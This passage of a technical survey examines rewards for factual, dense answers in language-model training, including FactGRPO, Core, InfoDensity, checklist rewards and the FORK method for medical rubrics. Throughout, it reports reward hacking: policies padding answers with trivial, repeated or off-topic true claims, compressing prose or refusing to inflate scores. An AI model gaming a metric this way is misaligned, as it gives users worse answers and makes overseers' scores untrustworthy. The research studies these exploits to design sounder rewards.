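| Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO | 25.4 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 62.4% | 47.1% |

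The untrained model wrote 1.4 filler claims per biography, and FactGRPO wrote 1.1. On Alpaca-Fact the figures were 4.0 and 4.4. Across all methods with long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. These drops are probably overestimates, because when two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed.

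The training was also too short to show what happens when a policy fully optimizes the reward. It ran for 400 steps, about a tenth as many as in the original study, and updated small add-on matrices instead of all the model's weights. The average reward barely moved, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Precision on biographies rose by 1 point, compared with 21 in the original study. The relevance term made no measurable difference, but it could hardly have made one when the model learned so little. The filler in these answers therefore mostly reflects how the model wrote before this reward had much influence.

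Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) got a larger effect from a longer run. In *Only Say What You Know*, they trained several models with a VeriScore reward based on the same work. Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K rose from 61.5 to 68.0, while the averages for two smaller Qwen3 models fell slightly. These results support the claim that the reward can improve the original model's factual scores, although F1@K doesn't measure how much of the gain came from easy truths.

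Their own method shows that a high F1@K doesn't require a long answer. It trains a model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to write its answer from the reliable steps. Qwen3-14B's answers became 61% shorter, and its F1@K rose from 67.5 to 73.1. Dropping doubtful claims raises precision, and recall falls only slightly if enough true claims remain.

### Long answers and one-word answers

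Two of the other methods that Amatya and colleagues tested changed length in opposite directions. KnowRL gives +2 for a correct short answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. After KnowRL training, the model made 33.1 claims per Alpaca-Fact answer, up from 29.4, and its precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 28.1%. FAITH also uses short questions with known answers, but the biographies written by its model shrank from 274 words to 3.

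Much of each change came before the rewards were applied. Both methods first train the model to imitate example answers. After that stage alone, FAITH's biographies were already 3 words long, and KnowRL's already contained about 31 claims. After reinforcement learning, FAITH's biographies were still 3 words long and KnowRL's contained about 30 claims. On Alpaca-Fact, reinforcement learning did lengthen KnowRL's answers, from about 30 claims to 33.

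FAITH's answers show that precision is a weak measure. They had the highest precision on biographies, 37.4%, but averaged only 0.4 true claims each, and their F1@20 was below 0.04.

### Raising the score with trivial and repeated claims

Besides finding irrelevant facts, a policy can raise its precision by stating the obvious or repeating one safe point. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested both tricks in *Core* by training models to use them.

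The researchers wrote a few example biographies full of trivial statements, and others that repeated easy facts in different words. They used these examples to generate training data for two models, Mistral-7B and the much older and weaker GPT-2. They then measured precision with FActScore, a 2023 metric that checks claims in biographies against Wikipedia.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
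|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 can produce few true facts about most of these people, but its trivial biographies outscored Mistral's ordinary ones by 28 points. Repetition didn't work as well for GPT-2, perhaps because a model needs at least one true fact to repeat. Gains were smaller where ordinary answers already scored well. On medical questions, ordinary answers from Mistral scored 83.4%, trivial ones 83.6% and repetitive ones 87.3%.

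In another test, the researchers took ordinary biographies and made about half of their true claims false. They then added sentences from the models trained to write trivial or repetitive text. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals. Averaging over claims therefore lets easy true claims offset serious errors.

These models were trained to cheat, so the results don't show how common the tricks are in normal answers. *DnDScore* (2024) applied Core's duplicate filter to ordinary biographies, and FActScore changed by less than two points in most cases and by almost four in one. Repetition seems to distort the metric only slightly until something encourages a model to repeat itself, which training on the metric could do.

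### Filters, weights and all-or-nothing scores

The Core filter in the table works on the claims before anyone checks them. It gives each claim the weight

weight = −log P(claim | what is true of almost anyone)

where the condition includes statements such as "this person exists" and "this person breathes". A claim that has a 99% chance of being true given those statements gets a weight of 0.01, and one with a 1% chance gets 4.6. Core then selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. From "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", it would keep the second. Precision is then the share of the selected claims that are true.

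This removes trivial and repeated claims, but not irrelevant ones, such as the facts about the Shaolin Temple. Jiang and colleagues suggest multiplying the weight by a relevance judgement, which would give such facts no weight. They also warn that Core depends on the models that estimate these probabilities and implications, and that it may not stop every trick.

Relevance is hard to check. SAFE, another metric from 2024, had a relevance check, but *VERISCORE* dropped the check because it was slow and expensive and unexpectedly removed verifiable claims. Amatya and colleagues' filter had poor accuracy on the claims it removed, which suggests that the problem remains.

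Other proposals use degrees of importance instead of a yes-or-no relevance check. In *MAD-Fact* (2025), precision is the total weight of the true claims divided by the total weight of all claims. If the five irrelevant claims in the earlier example had zero weight, precision would stay at 8/10. *Beyond Precision* (2026) applies a similar idea to recall. It extracts reference facts from retrieved documents and weights them by relevance and salience, so an irrelevant claim can't count towards recall even if it is true. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a simpler test that checks each sentence against the question alone to catch claims that are trivially true.

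In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewarded the policy for covering a checklist of reference claims. To build the checklist for each question, they sampled eight answers from the starting model, kept the claims that Wikipedia supported, and removed duplicates and unimportant items. A separate term rewarded the average truthfulness of all the policy's claims, and every version of the reward included a length penalty.

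Their tests on Qwen2.5-14B show why both parts matter. On questions that call for long, encyclopedic answers, the starting model had a recall (at K = 32) of 0.66 and a precision of 0.44. Training on truthfulness alone cut recall to 0.37 but raised precision to 0.72. Training on the checklist alone left both almost unchanged, with recall at 0.68 and precision at 0.42. The researchers' preferred combination reached a recall of 0.68 and a precision of 0.55.

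The fall in recall contrasts with the results of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, whose precision-only reward increased the number of true claims. The formulas may partly explain the difference, since the truthfulness reward gives full marks to a single claim that is certainly true, whereas S/(1 + T) gives it only half. But the models and questions also differ, so the cause is uncertain.

Li, Wang and colleagues also found a case in which rewarding the number of claims helped. When they trained a different model on FActScore alone, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's only 29.6% of the time on one set of questions. Adding a reward for the number of claims raised this to 70.3%. In the other study, a reward for detail lowered the win rate, so the effect of such a reward may depend on what the answers lacked before training.

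An all-or-nothing score avoids averaging. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims earns 0.60 on average, and one with 20 earns 0.36. Adding easy true claims can't make up for an error, and each further claim adds some risk of scoring 0.

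The researchers compared this all-or-nothing reward with one equal to the share of claims that VeriScore marks as true, using the model Qwen3-8B. Both rewards reduced factual errors in long answers. But the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 54.7% to 42.2% with the VeriScore reward, compared with 53.9% with the all-or-nothing reward. The model trained with the VeriScore reward tended to write vaguer, higher-level descriptions. When the researchers instead rewarded the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the model wrote correct but less relevant statements.

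Training with the all-or-nothing reward cut the average biography from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Nearly all the claims removed were wrong or unsupported. This result required a strong enough penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a weaker penalty, the policy learned to avoid contradictions by writing brief, uninformative answers, and its win rate fell.

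## Criteria that reward more ideas per word

A reward for each true claim ignores how many words the claim takes. Dividing the number of ideas by the length of the text penalizes padding, but it also creates other incentives, most of which follow from simple arithmetic.

### The arithmetic of density

If the reward is the number of ideas in an answer divided by the number of words, adding a passage raises the reward only if the passage has more ideas per word than the answer already has. An answer with three passages, containing 4 ideas in 20 words, 3 in 30 and 2 in 40, scores 9/90, or 0.10. Deleting the last passage raises the score to 0.14, and deleting the second as well raises it to 0.20. The same applies within the remaining passage, so the single densest phrase gets the highest score.

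Cutting a word that carries no counted idea always raises the ratio of ideas to words. The ratio rises by 0.5% in a 200-word answer and by 5.3% in a 20-word one, so the incentive to cut gets proportionally stronger as answers get shorter. Articles and connectives such as "because" can be cut with the least effect on the idea count, so a policy that follows this incentive ends up writing compressed text.

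Adding a constant c to the denominator, so that the reward is n/(w + c), reduces the penalty for length, and the choice of c largely determines how long the best answer is. The three answers compared in the first section make 5 points in 50 words, 8 in 160 and 4 in 20. The 20-word answer ranks first with c = 50, the 50-word answer with c = 120, and the 160-word answer with c = 200.

Ideas per sentence is easier to exploit. The three sentences "Ice floats because it is less dense than water. Water expands when it freezes. The molecules form an open lattice." score 1.33 if they make four claims. Joining them with "which" and "as" produces one sentence that scores 4, though it is one word longer. A bulleted list without full stops might also count as one sentence. This ratio doesn't limit total length either, since a policy can keep adding clauses as long as each one contains a new idea.

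Many judges form an overall impression of density without calculating a ratio. Such a judge may respond only to the number of ideas it notices, in which case it would prefer the 160-word answer, the least dense of the three. In Hu and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-4 chose the densest answers least often, though it had not been asked to judge density.

All of these are derivations, not experimental findings, and a policy in training may never discover some of the shortcuts.

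### Training runs that come close

There seems to be no published experiment that trained a policy on distinct ideas per sentence. Perhaps the nearest is a small pilot by Mishra, Awasthi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models*, which rewarded different words per word. For an answer of n words, u of them different, the main part of the reward is

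reward = min(n/50, 1) + u/n

with a bonus of 0.3 for punctuation and a deduction of 0.3 for answers under five words. A word that hasn't appeared yet raises the second term at any length. Below 50 words even a repeated word usually pays, because it adds 0.02 to the first term and, at the starting model's averages, takes only about 0.012 from the second.

After about 150 steps of PPO, the average answer to 100 test prompts had grown from 34.2 to 62.8 tokens, and the share of different words had risen from 0.42 to 0.55. The reward encourages both changes. But using more different words doesn't necessarily mean expressing more ideas, and a list of synonyms would score very well. The reported rewards are also hard to reconcile with the formula. An average answer from the starting model should earn about 1.4, yet the paper reports average rewards of around 0.5 late in training. The training answers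 may have been much shorter than the test answers, or the code may differ from the published formula.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, included an explicit penalty for low information density. Their reward for long answers is

reward = f − 0.2 × format penalty − 0.2 × density penalty

where f is 1 if a judge finds support for every claim and 0 otherwise. The density penalty is 0 for a "rich and comprehensive answer", 0.5 for an answer with some additional relevant information, and 1 for one that answers the question sufficiently with no extra details. A direct answer that wastes no words therefore gets the full penalty. Despite its name, the scale measures the amount of information, and the paper also uses the average number of claims per answer as its measure of density.

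The judge's actual prompt words the scale differently. The top mark requires a "complete, clear, and concise explanation," and overly verbose answers lose marks. Neither version has the judge compare the number of ideas with the number of words.

The researchers trained two small models for 140 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table shows the version they used in later experiments, in which the model also summarised its reasoning for the judge to check. Facts Grounding contains questions about a supplied document, FActScore contains requests for biographies, and LongFact contains open factual questions.

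| Model and test | Claims per answer, before | Claims per answer, after | Fully supported answers, before | Fully supported answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, Facts Grounding | 14.2 | 5.4 | 35.0% | 79.4% |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 19.7 | 11.3 | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 23.3 | 15.9 | 32.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, Facts Grounding | 8.5 | 4.2 | 47.1% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 16.6 | 8.0 | 5.0% | 44.2% |
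| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 22.6 | 14.7 | 38.0% | 73.0% |

The number of claims fell by 32–62%, although the density penalty was supposed to prevent uninformative answers. This is unsurprising given the weights, because an all-or-nothing score favours answers with fewer claims. If each claim has an 85% chance of passing, roughly the untrained models' accuracy on Facts Grounding, cutting an answer from ten claims to four gains about 0.33 on average, while the density penalty can subtract at most 0.2.

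Some of the drop on biographies comes from refusals, which contain no claims and count as correct. The trained Qwen models refused about 30% of those questions and the MiMo models about 20%. If the untrained models refused none, refusals account for roughly half of the drop. The paper doesn't report words per answer, so it's unclear whether the answers became denser or sparser.

Wang, Yang and colleagues then tried two other ways of rewarding density. In the first, a judge compared the policy's answer with one from the model before training, and the policy earned a point if the judge considered its answer more information-dense. The judge was supposed to ignore accuracy. This reward didn't meaningfully increase the number of claims. The researchers suspect that the original model's long answers contained so many false statements that the judge kept choosing the shorter, more accurate ones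 anyway. The judge may instead have taken "density" literally, in which case a shorter answer could win on the stated criterion.

The second reward was the number of claims divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. If the original answer made 20 claims, each claim added 0.05 to the reward before weighting, regardless of its truth or length. This reward produced more claims late in training, but it had the lowest accuracy of the three density rewards on all three tests.

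In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues included a term meant to ensure conciseness and information density, but it only penalizes length, and only when an answer approaches the maximum length. A short answer that conveys almost nothing therefore loses no points.

### Density at a fixed length

Holding length constant removes the incentive to write less, but it also makes density and total content impossible to tell apart. If every answer has 70 tokens, the one with the most entities is also the densest. In 2023, Adams and colleagues produced summaries of about 70 tokens each with rising entity density. These summaries can't show whether a judge rewards density or total content, but they can show how much content readers want in a fixed space.

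Four of the paper's authors read all five versions of each summary in random order and chose the best. GPT-4 rated every version from 1 to 5 on several qualities.

| Version | Entities per token | Readers' first choices | GPT-4: informative | GPT-4: coherence | GPT-4: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.34 | 4.96 | 4.41 |
| 2 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.62 | 4.92 | 4.58 |
| 3 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.67 | 4.84 | 4.57 |
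| 4 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.74 | 4.75 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.73 | 4.61 | 4.58 |

Readers chose the second version most often, while GPT-4's overall rating peaked at the fourth, but neither peak is sharp. GPT-4's ratings of the last four versions differ by at most 0.04. Agreement among the readers was only 0.112, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and one of the four readers chose the fourth version most often.

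The prompt told GPT-4 to write the first version with "overly verbose language and fillers", such as "this article discusses". The large improvement from the first version to the second may therefore come as much from removing filler as from adding entities.

Adams and colleagues infer that readers prefer a density of about 0.15, close to the 0.151 of human-written summaries and above the 0.122 that GPT-4 produced with an ordinary prompt. They base this estimate on the median choice, which was the third version. The most popular version had a density of 0.129, so the evidence for an exact optimum is weak. There is stronger evidence that readers liked the densest version less than the three before it.

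Extra entities can make a summary worse. For example, the second version of a summary about a French television network described a powerful cyberattack on it, "as confirmed by director Yves Bigot". To make room for the network's audience and partners, the third version opened with the network "under a cyberattack confirmed by director Yves Bigot". This is hard to parse, and the reader preferred the less dense version. In another case, the denser version added the names of the goal-scorers in a football match and was preferred.

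Small differences in rating could matter in training because GRPO rescales them. If the five versions formed one group, the densest would get an advantage of +0.42 with GPT-4's average overall ratings as the reward, but −0.59 with the readers' first choices as the reward. Training on GPT-4's ratings would therefore encourage summaries that these readers tended to reject.

No one seems to have since replicated the result with independent readers. *Chain of Summaries* (2025) reports better results than the 2023 method, Chain of Density, but it measures how well a language model can answer questions using the summaries. That is a reasonable test for text that software will read, though it doesn't measure how much effort a person needs to read the summaries.

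### What dense text costs a reader

Dense writing can be easy to read. *PLANTS* (2024) compared ways of summarising plans and measured *lexical density*, the share of words that are nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs. GPT-4o's summaries had the highest lexical density, and people also rated them the easiest to understand. The competing summaries came from simpler methods, though, so GPT-4o's may have been easier to understand because their sentences were better written.

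Psycholinguists have studied reading difficulty more directly, usually by measuring how long people take to read particular words and constructions. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) review this work in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* People slow down at words that are hard to predict. They also have trouble when related words are far apart, because they must remember the first until they reach the second. Stacks of nouns such as "reader-patience budget" can disrupt reading because the reader must work out which noun modifies which.

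A predictable word carries little information, so a writer who maximises information per word would leave it out, but people often include it. In English, "that" is optional in a sentence like "I think (that) he left", and speakers include it more often when what follows is less predictable. According to the theory of *uniform information density*, they use the extra word to spread information evenly and avoid overloading the listener. This research suggests that a word can be worth including even if it adds no idea of its own, but it doesn't supply an ideal density because it studied grammatical constructions rather than ideas per word.

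Clark and colleagues looked for hard-to-read features in the output of 14 models. To separate wording from content, they compared each sentence with a paraphrase made by machine-translating it into Japanese and back. In almost every case, sentences from the nine frontier and near-frontier models contained rare word pairs more often than their paraphrases did. The same was largely true of relative clauses without "that", and of inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject, as when a problem "bites".

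Translation software favours common phrasing, so it would remove some unusual wording from any text. But text from the Llama models and the untuned version of Olmo, an open model, changed little under the same procedure. Within the Olmo family, the effect was larger in the instruction-tuned model than in the untuned one, and largest in the reasoning model, which suggests that later training is responsible. Clark and colleagues didn't test readers, so the claim that these texts are hard to read is inferred from earlier studies.

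Compression can also remove content that readers want. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave models arbitrary restrictions, such as avoiding commas or the word "the". The models' answers shrank, even though they could have followed the restrictions and still written full answers. GPT-4o listed the claims in the unrestricted answers and checked how many remained in the restricted ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 38% of its claims in about 27% of the original length, so its density on this measure rose by roughly 40%.

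A reward for claims per word would favour those restricted answers. Ten evaluators with technical training, who didn't know which answer was which, rated them 46.9% lower for comprehensiveness. The claim count covers only eight of the 40 prompts included in the ratings.

When a judge in the study rated answers one at a time, the restrictions seemed to lower quality by only 3.5%. When the same judge saw a model's restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, the drop was 23%. A judge that sees only a compressed answer may not notice what is missing, so under a density criterion a model can easily make its answers look dense by leaving content out.

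### Telegraphic prose after training

Clark and colleagues also ran the closest thing to a controlled test of compression. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event could be expressed in a longer or shorter sentence, for example with or without an optional "that". Because the event fixes the content, a length penalty here works like a reward for ideas per word.

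The researchers varied the strength of the length penalty and trained three copies of the model at each setting. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, any length penalty made all three copies use the shorter form almost every time, whereas people vary their choice with the context. For constructions with an optional "that", the probability of the shorter form was above 98%. Penalising drift made the shift toward shorter forms more gradual but didn't prevent it.

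The habit also spread to constructions with "that" absent from training. It spread much less to unrelated constructions, where only one of four tests, the one on possessives, showed an effect, and only without the drift penalty. A density reward may therefore teach specific ways of saving words before it teaches a general telegraphic style.

Stronger compression does produce that style, at least in reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) alternates between a phase that shortens a model's reasoning and a phase that restores accuracy. In the first phase, sentences shrink to fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd". Most of these fragments disappear in the second phase, so the style seems to depend on continued pressure to be brief.

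The prose that assistants write for users may have moved in the same direction. People have nicknamed the compressed English of coding agents "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng discusses a translator he built to help readers understand it.

The Chinese technology outlet IT之家, in *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), reported an explanation of why Claude's writing had got worse from an Anthropic engineer who works on its fine-tuning. He said that recent Claude models had trained heavily on mathematics, code and writing technical explanations for other AI models. He said they had learned to write for readers with far more working memory than people have, which people found too dense. He thought that more training on mathematics and code requires larger rewards for simple, readable explanations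 to balance it.

This is one engineer's account, without published data, but it is consistent with the arithmetic, since compressing an explanation shouldn't lower its score if the judge can easily unpack it. The engineer also said that Claude Opus 5.5 struck a better balance. Clark and colleagues found fewer hard-to-read features in Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. They offer a similar explanation, that rewards for correct answers and limits on how much text a model can handle together favour compressed language. They present this as a hypothesis because they couldn't observe the training of the large commercial models.

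A prompt in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) asks for "extreme information density" in text meant for another language model and tells the writer to "completely abandon human readability". The required format replaces explanations with arrows and symbols and uses the shortest words from any language. A density criterion that doesn't specify a human reader allows this kind of writing.

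Developers can also reward text for spreading information evenly instead of densely. In *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization*, Li and Xu (2026) train on pairs of answers with an objective that measures how smoothly information is spread, both across the whole text and from one point to the next. On tests of instruction following, their method performed about as well as SimPO, a leading alternative, and sometimes better. Their analysis of clauses where "that" is optional suggests that the trained models distribute information more like people do. These results don't show that people find the text easier to read.

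### Density rewards for reasoning traces

Density is more natural to reward in reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its answer, because they don't have to suit a human reader. *InfoDensity* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a dense trace as one in which the model's uncertainty about what to write next falls quickly and stays low.

They divide the trace into 50-token chunks and measure the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions in each. Every chunk then takes the highest entropy found from that chunk to the end of the trace, so late uncertainty counts against everything before it. If M is the average of these values, the reward for a correct answer is

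reward = (1 − M/log 20) × exp(−λz)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the response is longer than the average for its group. A wrong answer earns 0.

If a trace has four chunks with entropies of 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, M is 0.45 and the first factor is 0.85. Adding a fifth chunk that repeats the conclusion, with an entropy of 0.1, lowers M to 0.38 and raises the factor to 0.87. The entropy term can therefore reward predictable filler, and only the second factor discourages it. With λ = 0.05, the main setting, a response one standard deviation longer than average loses about 5%.

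The table gives averages over three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.5% | 50.8% | 11,100 | 7,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.1% | 72.2% | 8,500 | 4,500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.0% | 78.1% | 8,900 | 4,200 |

Accuracy rose in all three models as responses became 32–53% shorter. Part of the gain comes from finishing within the token limit. After training, the smallest model solved 27.6% of the 381 problems it had originally failed. In almost all of those cases, the original model had used up its 16,384 tokens without giving an answer. Responses also became 34% shorter on problems the model solved both before and after training, which is better evidence that it learned to drop unnecessary steps.

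The results depend heavily on λ, which sets the balance between the two factors. With λ = 0.05, a correct response one standard deviation shorter than average receives 1.1 times the reward of a correct response one standard deviation longer than average, if their entropy terms are equal. With λ = 0.5, it receives 2.7 times the reward. In a test on the smallest model, values of λ from 0.01 to 0.1 gave a validation accuracy of 57–60%. At 0.5, responses became extremely short and accuracy fell to about 37%, even though wrong answers received no reward.

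## Criteria that penalise filler

In a rubric that adds up points, a single criterion against padding can be too weak to stop a policy from padding its answers. Suppose the criterion is worth 5 of 100 points, and padding gains 12 points on other criteria, for example by naming topics that the rubric lists. The padded answer then scores 7 points higher than it would have without the padding.

The judge may also miss the padding. If it detects padding only 60% of the time, a 5-point penalty deducts 3 points on average, and the penalty would have to be 20 points to cancel a gain of 12.

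Once an answer has enough filler to fail a yes-or-no item, adding more doesn't lower its score on that item. If every answer in a GRPO group fails the item, the item has no effect on training from that group.

### A general item against off-topic text

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on checklists that a larger model wrote for 130,000 user instructions. In early experiments, the trained models sometimes wrote a high-level overview of the response instead of the response itself. The researchers took this as a sign of reward hacking and added the same item to every checklist. It requires the response to address the request "without excessive or off-topic information" and to use a tone that suits the context.

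The item has the maximum weight of 100, but its share of the total depends on the other items in the checklist. One of the paper's examples, a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, has two other items weighted 100 each, so the item would get a third of the total. Another example, a question about dyspraxia in the fire service, has five other items with a combined weight of 420, so its share would be 19%. With 30 other items at 100 each, it would be 3%. The item therefore counts least in long checklists, which also tend to offer the most points for extra text.

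The judge scores each item from 0 to 100, and the researchers average 25 such scores. More filler can keep lowering this average, even after the first instance. But the paper doesn't compare training with and without the item that penalises filler, and it doesn't report answer lengths. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 2.7 points, but by only 0.9 after adjusting for length, so its answers probably got somewhat longer.

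Another option is to make some faults impossible to offset. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the weighted sum of criteria by a gate that is 0 if the answer gets stuck in a repetition loop or mixes languages, and 1 otherwise. An answer with either fault therefore scores 0, regardless of how many points it earns on the other criteria.

Gates work best for faults that are rare and easy to detect. A gate that closed at the first unnecessary sentence would score almost every long answer 0, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. Yu and colleagues trained their model on questions about images and didn't test the repetition gate separately, so its effect on padding is unknown.

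### Adding items to medical rubrics

In *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues tested two remedies that Mahmoud and colleagues had suggested, reweighting and adding criteria that penalise faults. They trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same collection of medical rubrics, using GRPO for three passes through the data. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, judged the outputs during training, and GPT-5.4 evaluated the results.

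The table includes the paper's own reward, FORK, and several alternatives. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.4, without seeing the rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. The fourth column is average coverage divided by average length, a rough measure of density.

| Reward | Average length (characters) | Coverage | Coverage points per 1,000 characters | Win rate |
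|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 2,432 | 22.6% | 9.3 | – |
| Coverage | 9,195 | 35.7% | 3.9 | 3.1% |
| Coverage, more weight on absence-based criteria | 9,106 | 36.4% | 4.0 | 8.5% |
| Coverage, new criteria written during training | 8,736 | 38.7% | 4.4 | 10.6% |
| Coverage, two added items | 8,457 | 37.6% | 4.4 | 4.3% |
| Same two tests applied to every sentence | 4,312 | 33.8% | 7.8 | 44.0% |
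| Judge's overall preference | 3,584 | 27.5% | 7.7 | 65.4% |
| FORK (β = 1) | 3,533 | 32.5% | 9.2 | 68.0% |

One of the two added items requires every part of the answer to be necessary, with nothing "included only to sound thorough". The other requires every claim to be correct. Together they shortened answers by only 8% compared with the ordinary coverage reward, and the win rate barely changed. GPT-5.4 rated the untrained model's conciseness at 5.58 out of 7. After training, the rating was 1.85 with the added items and 1.14 without them. The model trained with the items also met fewer of the rubrics' original absence-based criteria (34.0%) than the model trained without them (37.2%).

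The strict wording may be part of the problem. Read literally, the first item fails any answer with a single superfluous sentence. GPT-5.4 considered only 46.6% of the sentences in an average untrained answer both necessary and correct, so nearly every answer would fail under a strict reading, and the items would rarely distinguish between answers. The paper doesn't report how often answers met the items or how much weight the items carried.

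Increasing the weight of the absence-based criteria shortened answers by only 1%. These criteria carry 8.6% of the weight in the medical rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, so tripling their weights would raise that share to only 22%. Some of them concern errors, and a heavier penalty for errors needn't discourage text that is true but useless. The test also didn't isolate the effect of the weights, because the judge chose new ones for each answer separately, partly based on that answer's faults.

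Ryu and colleagues capped the context at 2,000 tokens, or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English, so many of the longest answers probably hit the limit. Without the cap, the coverage reward might have made them even longer. One user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The model trained on coverage recommended the antihistamine cetirizine four times. It answered the question, wrote "Stay well!", and then started again with more detail.

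### How FORK scores an answer

FORK combines coverage with a measure of how much of the answer is useful. For each answer, it works as follows.

1. The judge checks the answer against the rubric in the usual way, which gives the coverage, R.
2. A model splits the answer into units of about one sentence each. It discards greetings, headings and transitions.
3. For every criterion that the answer meets, the judge lists all the sentences that contribute to meeting it. Those sentences share one unit of credit equally, and a sentence can collect credit from several criteria.
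4. The judge sees the sentences and their credit, but not the rubric, and picks a threshold for this answer. A sentence is necessary if its credit reaches the threshold. The judge's instructions also tell it to remove sentences that repeat an earlier necessary one.
5. The judge checks the facts in each sentence. A single error makes the whole sentence incorrect.
6. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct.

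The reward is then

reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

or 0 if P and R are both 0. With β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, which F1@K also uses for claims, and a larger β gives coverage more influence.

Suppose an answer has six sentences and meets three criteria, each worth one unit of credit split equally among the sentences that meet it. Sentence 1 meets the first criterion alone, sentences 2, 3 and 4 together meet the second, and sentences 1 and 5 together meet the third. Sentence 1 therefore gets 1.5 units, sentences 2 to 4 get 0.33 each, sentence 5 gets 0.5 and sentence 6 gets none. With a threshold of 0.25, the first five sentences count as necessary. If sentence 5 contains an error, four of the six sentences are both necessary and correct, so precision is 0.67.

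With a threshold of 0.40, only sentences 1 and 5 would count as necessary, and precision would fall to 0.17. If coverage is 0.5, this would lower the reward from 0.57 to 0.25. Under its instructions, the judge should choose a low threshold for questions that call for a list or a series of steps, where many sentences may reasonably share one criterion, and a higher one for questions that a few points can answer.

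FORK also changes the arithmetic in the 100-point example. An answer with 20 sentences, 10 of which pass, and a coverage of 0.50 earns a reward of 0.50. If ten sentences of padding raise coverage by 12 points but only one of them passes, precision falls to 11/30 and the reward falls to 0.46. At least three of the ten would have to pass for the padding to raise the reward. Each further sentence that fails lowers precision again.

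The harmonic mean matters because a simple average would reward extreme brevity. A one-sentence answer with a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.05 has an average of 0.53, higher than the 0.45 of a fuller answer with a precision of 0.5 and a coverage of 0.4. The harmonic mean is 0.10 for the short answer and 0.44 for the fuller one. Ryu and colleagues also trained a policy on the simple average. Its coverage was 26.2%, compared with 32.5% for the policy trained on the harmonic mean, and its precision was only 2 points higher.

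### What FORK changed

On the medical questions, FORK achieved about three quarters of the ordinary reward's gain in coverage with about a sixth of its growth in length. With β = 1.25, coverage was 35.8%, the same as with the ordinary reward, and answers were less than half as long. This is an advance on *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, in which none of the medical training set-ups gained much coverage while keeping answers short.

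Training with FORK didn't make the answers denser than the untrained model's. Coverage per 1,000 characters was 9.2 with FORK and 9.3 before training, so FORK mostly prevented the dilution that the coverage reward causes. This measure is crude, but it gives no sign that penalising filler compressed the text. GPT-5.4 still rated the answers less concise than before training (4.49, down from 5.58), but more complete (5.73, up from 4.83).

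Most of the reduction in length came from judging sentences instead of whole answers. Asking the judge whether each sentence was necessary and correct, without any sharing of credit, cut the average from 9,195 characters to 4,312. The two added items had similar wording but hardly any effect when each covered the whole answer. Judging each sentence gives partial credit, so an answer with five useless sentences scores better than one with fifteen.

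Ryu and colleagues also tried replacing the general test of necessity with specific rules for each question, such as a rule against explaining how a stroke happens to someone who asked only what to do before the ambulance arrives. Answers were 6,748 characters long with rules written before training and 6,699 with rules rewritten at every step. They were probably this long because a list of forbidden kinds of filler allows every other kind. FORK instead counts a sentence as unnecessary unless it earns credit.

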